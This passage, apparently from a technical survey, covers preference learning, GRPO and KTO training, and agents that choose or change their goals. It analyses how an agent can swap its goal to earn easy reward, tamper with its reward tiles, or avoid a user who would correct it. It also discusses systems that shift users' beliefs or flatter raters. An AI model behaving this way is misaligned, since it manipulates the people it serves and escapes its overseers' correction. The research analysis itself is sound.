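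Chen's mechanism doesn't make human loss aversion an illusion. Most estimates of the loss weight come from experiments with small or hypothetical sums, and losing ten dollars in a laboratory brings hardly anyone closer to bankruptcy. The mechanism could explain those choices only if people carried over habits from situations in which losses were dangerous, which Chen does not test.

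## Reference points in training from feedback

Developers of language models can't write down a formula for a helpful answer, so they often show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the choices. The reward function therefore depends on how people judge the answers. Someone who measures each answer against the best possible one, using it as a reference point, will choose differently from someone who only adds up good and bad features. Training adds a second reference point, an average score that the training rule subtracts from each reward before changing the model.

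### What a judge compares

People can judge robots and game-playing agents in the same way, by comparing two short stretches of behaviour, called segments. Most methods assume that a judge tends to prefer the segment with more total reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(total reward of A − total reward of B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into one near 100%.

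Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best the agent could have done. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V*(first state) − [total reward + V*(last state)]

where V* is the value under the best policy. The probability of preferring A becomes σ(regret of B − regret of A).

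In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step until cell 5 and no discounting, the best values of cells 1 to 5 are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. A segment from cell 3 to cell 5 and a segment from cell 3 to cell 1 each have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts that judges split evenly between them. The regret is 0 for the segment that reaches cell 5 and −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4 for the other, so the regret model predicts that 98% of judges prefer the segment that reaches the goal.

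No agent can exceed the best achievable value, so a segment either matches this reference point or falls short of it, whereas a runner can beat a four-hour goal. The reference point also depends on the goal, so a judge who thinks the agent should be heading for cell 1 would have the opposite preference.

When outcomes are random, the regret model scores each action by the return the agent could expect from it. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that the instructions they receive may influence which one they judge.

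To compare the models, they taught people recruited online to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The prediction error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made.

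Regret is the better model here, though neither model predicts individual choices well. With enough preferences, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but regret did so more often when there were few. The participants had learned the rewards in advance and practised the task, so they had a good idea of what the van could achieve. People judging a long legal argument may not have a good idea of what the argument could achieve.

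If preferences between equally long segments depend on total reward, they can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward, however many a researcher collects. The constant changes both totals by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. A reward of +1 per step therefore fits people's choices exactly as well as −1, although an agent trained on +1 would avoid the goal forever. Preferences based on regret don't have this problem, because a constant that changes the best policy also changes which segments fall short of it.

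Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can take 0 for sure or accept a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. Judges who choose the segment with more reward rank winning above the sure thing and the sure thing above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Their choices therefore don't show that the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Judges who go by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the sure thing when it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

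### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but the fitting program assumes that they judge by total reward. The program looks for a number for each action in each state, such that the sums of these numbers explain people's choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

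A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which measures how much return an action gives up compared with the best one. In the corridor, every step to the right has an advantage of 0. A step left from cell 3 has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to get back. The program presents these numbers as rewards, although the true reward is −1 for both steps.

Treating the optimal advantage as a reward does little harm if its values are exact. The best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number, so the best policy stays the same under any discount factor. The advantage is the original reward with potential-based shaping, using V* as the potential. An agent can act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state, so training it to maximize the long-run sum of advantages only wastes effort.

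Real estimates contain errors, and preferences between equally long segments still don't determine the constant added to every number. If the program adds more than 1 to every number in the corridor, each round trip between cells 3 and 4 has a positive total, and the agent paces between them without ever finishing. Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 75 of them, treating the numbers as rewards performed differently from choosing the action with the highest number. The sign of the highest round-trip total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of the 75. Including steps after the end of an episode in the segments, with a reward of 0, partly corrects this by bringing the constant closer to its correct value.

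They also use the idea to reinterpret the training of chatbots. Developers have typically collected comparisons of single replies, then trained the model to maximize the score of its next reply, as if the discount factor were 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply also affects the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those effects, and maximizing it one reply at a time is correct. The code is the same in both cases. However, the advantage interpretation requires judges who can foresee where a reply will lead, and the paper's experiments use only small grid worlds.

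### Four attempts at one problem

A program can often check answers to mathematics and coding problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

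Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training rule makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the model later scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer now gets +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73.

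| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A correct answer receives less credit as more attempts in its group succeed, and none once they all do. The model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and such groups are common. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from one model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that these would make up 59% of groups with four attempts per problem and 44% with eight.

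### A baseline is a forecast

The group mean, or baseline, estimates how well the model does now, so although it seems to divide gains from losses, it resembles the runner's expectation more than her four-hour goal. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, its baseline is about 0.25, however well its developers want it to do. If all four attempts in a group fail, there is no update, whereas a person who missed a goal four times would presumably be disappointed.

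A good baseline can change partway through an answer. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve a problem and then state how confident they were. The expected reward for the confidence statement depends on whether the solution was right, so they compared statements that followed correct solutions only with each other, and did the same for wrong solutions. Checked against 32 fresh confidence statements per solution, this gave more accurate advantages than using the whole group's mean.

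Unlike the reference point in prospect theory, a suitable baseline has no effect on the average update. "Suitable" means that it doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. Imagine a model with one adjustable number θ, which answers correctly with probability p = σ(θ). After each answer, the training rule changes θ in proportion to

(reward − baseline) × (1 − p) if the answer was correct

(reward − baseline) × (−p) if it was wrong

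For p = 0.5, three different baselines give these changes:

| Baseline | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

With a baseline of 0, the model learns only from its successes. With a baseline of 1, a success counts for nothing and a failure counts as a loss, so the model learns only from its failures. The average change is the same in both cases because the multipliers 1 − p and −p average to zero, which cancels any constant subtracted from the reward. With a baseline of 0.5, every answer produces the same change. This reduces noise in learning, which is the purpose of a baseline. A developer who wanted a 90% success rate and subtracted 0.9 would also get an average of 0.25, so the target would not push the model any harder toward success.

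The group mean depends partly on the answer being scored, because that answer belongs to the group. Bay and Yearick show that, compared with using the mean of the other answers, this only multiplies every advantage by the same factor. The factor is 3/4 in a group of four, and a larger learning rate compensates for it.

Updates from below-baseline answers may still have a distinct role. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether each part of an update moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. In both GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, below-baseline updates opposed the above-baseline ones. Wang and colleagues think this opposition may help the model keep exploring alternatives.

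### What normalization changes

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the average update because the standard deviation differs between problems. With large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. A small improvement in p is then weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

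This can make a worse model score higher. Suppose a change raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 6% and lowers it on another from 50% to 48%. The sum of the two success rates falls by one percentage point, but GRPO's measure increases overall because it rises by 0.044 on the harder problem and falls by only 0.040 on the other.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias and remove the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. They also remove GRPO's division by the length of each answer. That division reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, which encourages the model to write longer wrong answers. But the difficulty bias can be useful. In a simulation with 6,000 one-number models like the one above, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, while Dr.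 GRPO reached 88%.

The extra weight on rare successes is riskier when they come from luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates an advantage of 3.87 for a single correct answer in a group of 16, compared with 1 for each correct answer in an evenly split group. The paper points out that a lucky guess receives the same large push as sound reasoning.

Normalization can also distort learning on a single question if the outcome is random. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model makes two predictions, 80% and 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened. If the event happens, the 90% prediction scores 0.12 more than the other, and if it doesn't, 0.69 less. On average it scores 0.04 less, as it should. But in a group of two, normalization always gives the better score +1 and the worse score −1. The 90% prediction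 then has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training favours it, because normalization has removed the difference in size between its rare large losses and its frequent small gains. People who rescaled payments to the range of each pair made a similar mistake when they preferred a symbol worth 0.75 points to one worth 2.5.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this overconfidence in practice. They trained a language model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. With GRPO, the model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.29 on average. Without the division, the gap was 0.04. Its yes-or-no predictions were correct almost equally often, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

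Training programs often discard groups in which all answers get the same reward, and this distorts the baseline in the groups that remain. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and makes four attempts. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the average success rate is 29%, so a correct answer's reward exceeds the baseline by less than it should. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves this for hard problems in general, and also proves that the rewards for wrong answers to easy problems fall too little below the baseline. Discarding the groups with identical rewards doesn't itself change the average update, because they contribute nothing to it, but replacing them with mixed groups gives very hard and very easy problems more weight.

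### What clipping changes

GRPO and PPO often make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much, they divide each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and they use this ratio for clipping. With clipping, a token stops contributing once its ratio passes a limit, for example above 1.2 if training is making the token more likely or below 0.8 if training is making it less likely.

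The baseline now matters because it affects the sign of the advantage, which determines which limit applies. Suppose the one-number model answers correctly 75% of the time, and each answer is a single token. Baselines of 0 and 1 give the same average update at first. With a baseline of 0, the model learns only from correct answers and stops when their probability reaches 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. With a baseline of 1, it learns only from wrong answers and stops when their probability falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the probability of a correct answer rises only to 0.8.

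On the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping did not make predictions overconfident, even with very tight limits. Clipping does introduce bias, but on their tasks this seems less harmful than the bias from normalization.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimization

A training rule can also use prospect theory's curve directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did this with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from single outputs that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. It measures how much more likely the model has become to produce output y for prompt x than a frozen copy of it, the reference model:

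r(x, y) = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the outputs the model currently produces. The value of an output is

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

and training minimizes the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for that kind of output.

The powers in prospect theory's formula caused numerical problems, so the logistic function replaces them. The parameter β controls how quickly this function flattens out. With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, a desirable output has a value of 0.5 at the reference point, 0.73 when r is 10 above it and 0.27 when r is 10 below. An output 50 above or below has less than 3% as much influence on training as one at the reference point. Examples that are very easy or very hard for the model therefore have little effect, which protects it from wrong labels but can also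 stop it from learning difficult material.

Here z₀ affects the average update because it is an input to a nonlinear function. It is still an expectation rather than a goal, since it depends on the model's current behavior. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with outputs written for other prompts.

Unlike the loss weight in prospect theory, the weights λ_D and λ_U depend on an output's label, not on which side of z₀ it falls. Both are 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that giving undesirable outputs more total weight may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

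In their experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of outputs. They also changed one part of KTO at a time and tested the resulting models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
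|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that is concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with λ_D = 2 and λ_U = 1 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Using a reference point improved performance by about four points, but the shape of the curve mattered more. Doubling the relative weight of undesirable outputs, close to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion estimate of 2.25, made the model worse on both tests. These results come from one small model, but they don't support the idea that training works better when it copies human loss aversion.

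KTO also applies its curve to an odd kind of outcome, the change in a model's probability of writing an answer. Prospect theory uses this kind of curve to describe how people value what happens to them, but a person who marks an answer as good has read the answer and doesn't know whether the model became more likely to write it.

### Humanline

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that DPO and PPO's clipped objective belong to the same family as KTO. Each member compares r with a reference point and applies a function that never decreases to the result. The definition doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, so membership shows only a loose resemblance to prospect theory.

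*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) includes GRPO in this family and adds the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, the distortion of probabilities. It seeks to explain why models usually learn better from their own fresh outputs (online training) than from a fixed collection (offline training). It argues that training should sample each output as often as people think the model would produce it. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, so their perceptions differ from the model's true probabilities, but fresh outputs, which follow those probabilities, usually match people's perceptions more closely than an old dataset does.

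They then show how to imitate this perception by randomly rejecting some tokens, and prove that clipping is the limiting case in which the random threshold for rejection becomes a fixed number. This weakens the link to psychology, because the values that describe human perception in their formula make the threshold vary widely.

If clipping works because it imitates perception, they reason, a model could learn from any good data that a training program filters in this way. Their method makes two changes to an existing training rule:

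- *Syncing.* Every k steps, the program replaces the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier.
- *Clipping.* It limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss.

They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. Online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions, as judged by another language model. The humanline versions closed this gap using the same offline data. For GRPO, training the humanline version this way was more than six times faster than online training.

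In the second experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when the model produced new answers only every 64 steps, although it trained on the same total number of answers. With the humanline changes, training on this schedule matched online training, and both solved about 59% of the test problems. Syncing at every step made training collapse, so the experiment used syncing every 12 to 24 steps instead.

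The method clearly works in these experiments, but they are weak evidence for the explanation of why it works. Most of the improvement came from syncing, and without it the model did no better than with ordinary offline training. The theory of perception mainly motivates the clipping, which produced the rest of the improvement. The method also needed good data, since results were worse when the original model assigned very low probability to the example answers. Nobody measured how people perceive a model's probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assume that the distortion has the same shape as in gambles for money.

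The mathematics result is especially hard to attribute to human perception, because a program marked the answers. The paper suggests that perception may still matter because the model reasons in language, a human abstraction. Alternatively, frequent syncing and clipping may keep old data from pushing the model too far, which would help whether or not a person read the answers.

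## When the agent can choose or change its goal

Suppose the agent in cell 3 of the corridor can spend a step changing its goal to any cell, as well as stepping left or right. Walking to its present goal, cell 5, has a value of 0.81. Changing its goal to cell 3 has a value of 0.9, because the agent is already there when the new goal takes effect. An agent that maximizes its return will therefore change its goal and stay where it is, and this will count as a success.

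The argument behind this result has three premises:

1. The reward depends on the goal.
2. The agent can influence the goal.
3. The agent scores each future reward by the goal it will hold when that reward arrives.

If all three hold, the agent can gain more by picking an easy goal than by getting better at a hard one. It won't always pick the easy goal, because a hard one might give a larger reward. If reaching cell 5 earned a reward of 2, walking there would be worth 1.62 and the agent would keep its goal.

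The first premise fails if an outsider rewards the agent for reaching cell 5 whatever its goal is, since changing the goal then brings no reward. The second fails for most of the systems described so far, because engineers choose their goals. Relabelling changes the goals in an agent's memory, but the training program does this, not the agent. The third premise concerns how the agent adds up rewards, not what it can do, so it is easy to miss. It fails if the agent scores the whole future by its present goal. If that goal is cell 5, switching to cell 3 and staying there is worth 0.

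### Agents that set their own goals

Some researchers deliberately build agents that generate and pursue their own goals. Colas and colleagues call these agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Their inspiration is children, who invent problems and judge for themselves whether they have solved them. They want a machine to acquire a wide range of skills without an engineer listing them in advance.

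An autotelic agent is rewarded for achieving goals it made up, so it has to learn how to represent goals, which ones to try and how to tell when it has succeeded. A bonus for novelty or surprise makes an agent explore but doesn't give it goals in this sense. Designers can often convert an ordinary goal-conditioned system into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside the agent. But an agent that also decides what counts as success needs some reason to prefer cell 5 to the cell it is already in.

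### Choosing goals by expected surprise

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) splits the problem into two levels. At the lower level, the goal is fixed, and the agent learns to reach it as usual, with a reward of 1 in the goal state. At the upper level, each action is the choice of a goal, and the agent's situation consists of its current goal and internal state. A subjective function is the value function of the upper level, and the scores it gives to goals depend on the agent choosing them.

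A designer could merge the two levels into one larger problem, just as the state and the goal could merge into a larger state. Gershman keeps them apart partly because an agent that has settled on a goal can search a much smaller space. But the agent may then persist with a bad goal, as people often do.

Gershman lists five criteria for a good subjective function:

- It leads the agent to master a broad range of goals, without cycling among a few.
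- It expands this range efficiently, by favouring achievable goals and moving on once the agent has achieved them.
- It reuses calculations that the agent already performs at the lower level.
- The agent can't easily raise its score by deceiving itself.
- It doesn't depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger is part of the state.

Ordinary value fails the first test, because an agent that maximizes it keeps choosing the nearest achievable goal. Gershman proposes expected prediction error instead. This is the discounted sum of the prediction errors δ that the agent will encounter while pursuing a goal:

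U(s, g) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V(s, g) − V̂(s, g)

V̂ is the agent's current estimate of the value, held fixed during the calculation, and V is the return it would actually get. The intermediate terms cancel as they did in potential-based shaping, with V̂ as the potential. The leftover term made no difference in shaping because the agent couldn't change it, but here the agent chooses the goal and V̂ differs between goals, so the term affects which goal it picks. Once it has picked one, the best route is the same as before.

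Suppose the agent in cell 3 has often walked to cell 5, has rarely walked to cell 1, and wrongly suspects a sixth cell lies behind the wall.

| Possible goal | Real value | Current estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, where it already is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| The imaginary sixth cell | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

An agent that picks the goal with the highest value chooses cell 3. One that picks the goal with the highest expected prediction error chooses cell 1 until practice has raised its estimate for that cell to 0.81.

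The same subtraction discourages self-deception. If the agent declared every cell rewarding at every step, each would be worth 10, but its estimates would soon reach 10 as well and the expected error would fall to 0. The agent could try to keep its estimates low by not learning. Gershman replies that slower learning lowers the value the agent obtains, which holds if the agent needs good estimates to act well. But an agent that acted on accurate estimates and scored its goals with a separate, outdated set could follow the optimal path to cell 1 every day and still expect a positive error of 0.51.

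There is also a question of what the agent does when it has nothing left to learn. Gershman suggests mixing the two measures:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

where α lies between 0 and 1. Once all the estimates are right, this equals αV. With α = 0.1, cell 3 then scores 0.1 and cell 5 scores 0.081, so the trivial goal wins after all. In a world with an endless supply of new goals this day may never come, but in a corridor of five cells it comes quickly.

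The formula for U is a proved identity, given the fixed estimate. Gershman argues that an agent using it would master many goals, but reports no simulations to test this and describes the framework as not yet a practical algorithm. One missing piece is the forecast. To determine that cell 1 is worth 0.81, the agent needs information that its estimate of 0.30 does not include. Gershman gives reasons for the first four criteria but only asserts that the fifth holds.

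The psychological evidence is suggestive. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz that Gershman describes, young children asked to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, while those invited to play a game to get it tended to jump for one higher up. People do sometimes choose goals that are harder than necessary, and in this case the harder goal teaches a child more about jumping. Other evidence is weaker because the theory is so flexible. It explains why people avoid medical tests by assuming that their estimates are too optimistic, and why pigeons prefer advance information about food by assuming that their estimates are too pessimistic. A better test would measure the estimates first and then use them to predict the choice.

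### Goals set for a later self

Adults who set themselves goals often expect to want an easier goal later and would like to stop themselves from taking it, which is the opposite of what worries the corridor agent's designer. Economists attribute this change in preference to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now.

*Goals and Psychological Accounting* (Koch and Nafziger, 2011) models a person as a series of selves who disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose that after x hours of study, further study brings future benefits at a rate of 10 − x and takes immediate effort at a rate of x. On Sunday, a student wants to study for five hours on Monday, because the two rates are equal after five hours. On Monday, she gives future benefits only half as much weight, so without a goal she would stop after 3 hours and 20 minutes.

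If she sets a goal of five hours and stops early, the effort she saves still feels like a gain, but getting a worse grade than she expected feels like a loss. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, and these feelings count as much as the outcomes, she will keep to any goal up to five hours that isn't too low. If on Monday she gave future benefits only 40% of their full weight, the highest goal she would keep to would be about 4 hours and 37 minutes. That is less than she wanted on Sunday but well above the 2 hours and 51 minutes she would manage without a goal.

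She might instead set a goal of ten minutes and enjoy beating it. Koch and Nafziger rule this out by assuming that goals work through expectations, and that she can't expect something she knows to be false. A student who is well prepared for an exam can't enjoy it more by telling herself that she will fail. The second premise of the corridor argument is therefore only partly true in their model, because a person can choose only goals she believes she will meet.

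The period a goal covers also matters. With a weekly target, the student can stop early on Monday and promise to catch up on Tuesday, but the model predicts that she will make up only part of the shortfall. With a daily target, she can't use that excuse. When results depend heavily on luck, though, a longer period has an advantage because good days can offset bad ones.

Hsiaw (2014), in *Goal-Setting and Self-Control*, shows that goals can work even if losses weigh no more than gains. A person holds a project whose payoff x rises and falls at random, and decides when to cash it in at a cost of 10. Beating or missing a goal r for the net payoff adds a further term, so the total is

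x − 10 + η(x − 10 − r)

where η measures how much the person cares about the goal. With suitable numbers, a patient person without a goal waits until x reaches 20, while an impulsive one cashes in at 15. If η is 0.5 and the impulsive person has a goal of 10, that person also waits until 20. Dividing the total by 1.5 gives x − 13.3, so the goal acts like an increase in the cost of stopping from 10 to 13.3. A constant can change behaviour here for the same reason as in the corridor with a trap: the person decides when the episode ends.

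More commitment isn't always better. With η = 1, the impulsive person waits until 30, which is too long, and a patient person with η = 0.5 waits until 40.

All this requires that the person inherits the goal from an earlier self and can't change it. In Hsiaw's model, someone who could reset the goal at the moment of cashing in would choose the lowest one possible, a net payoff of −10, and enjoy having beaten it. If the impulsive person with η = 0.5 expects to do this half the time, the payoff at which they cash in falls to 13.3, below the 15 they would have waited for with no goal. The corridor agent used the same trick, and restricting who may change the goal and when prevents it.

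Both theories are mathematical models, and both assume that people foresee their own weakness accurately.

### The weaker pull of invented rewards

People may also have some protection against easy goals if a reward that exists only because of a goal is worth less to them than an established one. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins call the ability to treat an arbitrary image as a reward a "hack" and the poorer learning that results a "bug". The experiments on compressed goals suggested that limited working memory explains much of the poorer learning, but weaker rewards may contribute too.

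Students said that points felt slightly more rewarding than goal images. In the best-fitting learning model, the goal image was worth 94% as much as a point on average for students whose goal image never changed. The uncertainty around that figure includes 100%, but students with lower percentages also showed a larger gap between learning from points and learning from goal images.

Molinaro and Collins speculate that the weaker signal is useful because it keeps people from becoming too attached to arbitrary goals. If so, a person who invents an easy goal gets less reward for reaching it than the corridor agent does. But the experimenters chose the goals in this study, so it doesn't show how rewarding people find goals they choose themselves.

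### Before, after or at each moment?

Hsiaw judges whether goal-setting helps by the preferences of the agent's early self, before it can cash in. That seems reasonable for procrastination, but the early self isn't always the better judge. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. She may have given in to temptation or changed her mind for good reasons.

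In one formal model, an AI system chooses actions, and a person whose reward function can change evaluates them. A parameter θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects this evaluation, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The system's actions can change both the world and θ. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

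The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so the reward is −100 for each step in which the system shows him one and 10 for each step in which it doesn't. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and the rewards then become 100 for showing him one and −100 for not doing so. The table adds up the rewards over three steps.

| Whose evaluation counts | Always show them | Never show them |
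|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 100 | 30 |

Bob is protected only in the first row. The corridor agent changes its goal at little loss, and the system in the third row converts Bob, because both count the rewards that follow a change at the new rate.

Carroll and colleagues argue that real systems make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time resemble the third row. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the second row, and may reward flattery if it wins raters over before they rate the reply.

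Judging outcomes by the person's original goal also has problems. If Bob starts as a believer, the best policy in the first row is to keep him one for ever, even if he later has doubts. This approach also does not always prevent influence. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step at −10.

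A shorter planning horizon discourages only some kinds of influence. In the third row, converting Bob is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Clickbait, however, raises the next reward and damages trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead has the strongest reason to use it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a better formula would not settle which of a person's reward functions to use. In their example, Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she is energetic she is glad of them and wants more. Her reward values are exactly the same as Bob's, so anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must rely on something those values omit, such as the difference between encouragement and manipulation. One candidate is the person's view of the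 change itself. Bob might object to becoming a believer, but these reward functions score the system's actions, so they can't represent that objection directly.

Adding θ to the state, as one can do with a goal, doesn't remove the difficulty. Either each step is scored with the θ at that step, which is the case in the third row, or the designer still has to choose which θ to use.

The most cautious of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana. All eight objectives either permit objectionable influence or are too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues tested them on small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

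### Judging the future by the present goal

For an agent that might alter its own goal, one proposal is simply to reject the third premise. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. The agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. At time k it maximizes

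R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

instead of letting each later state count according to the reward function in force at that time. The corridor agent with goal 5 then gains nothing by renaming cell 3.

The rule also gives the agent no reason to adopt a new goal for its own sake. An agent whose goal is to reach cell 5 will never practise walking to cell 1 unless that helps it reach cell 5. An autotelic agent therefore still needs a standard above its individual goals, such as Gershman's.

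The main objection is that an agent with the wrong goal will try to keep it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the mistake, and two tiles let the agent change its own rewards.

An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function leaves the tiles alone. It also foresees that it would stop collecting rocks after meeting the user, which is a loss by its present reward function, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks.

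A variant avoids this by planning as if the agent would keep pursuing its current goal even if its reward function changed. Since a correction has no effect in these plans, the agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a correction. In the example, it walks past the user on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it is just as indifferent to an accident that damages a correct reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two versions depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

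An agent can also treat the intended reward function as fixed but unknown and take corrections as evidence about it. Such an agent has an incentive to meet a trustworthy user, because the information helps it do what the user wants. Its behaviour depends on the designer's assumptions about how corrections relate to the user's real wishes. If those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. Its incentive to get information might also be strong enough that it interrogates the user.

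## Specifying rewards that depend on a goal

Suppose the designer of the corridor gives each cell one fixed reward, whatever the agent's goal. From cell 3, these rewards make a step right better, a step left better, or both equally good, so the agent does not reliably go right when sent to cell 5 and left when sent to cell 1. The designer therefore has to score each outcome together with the goal the agent was pursuing.

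A designer who includes the goal in the state can use a fixed reward function, but still has to choose a number for every outcome under every goal. Including the goal also doesn't settle whether one number per step can express everything a designer might want.

### When is one number enough?

The reward hypothesis says that it always is, because any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what this requires. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, which are records of everything that happened, and between gambles over histories. A reward function, together with a discount for each kind of step, can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

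- *Completeness.* The designer can compare any two gambles, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
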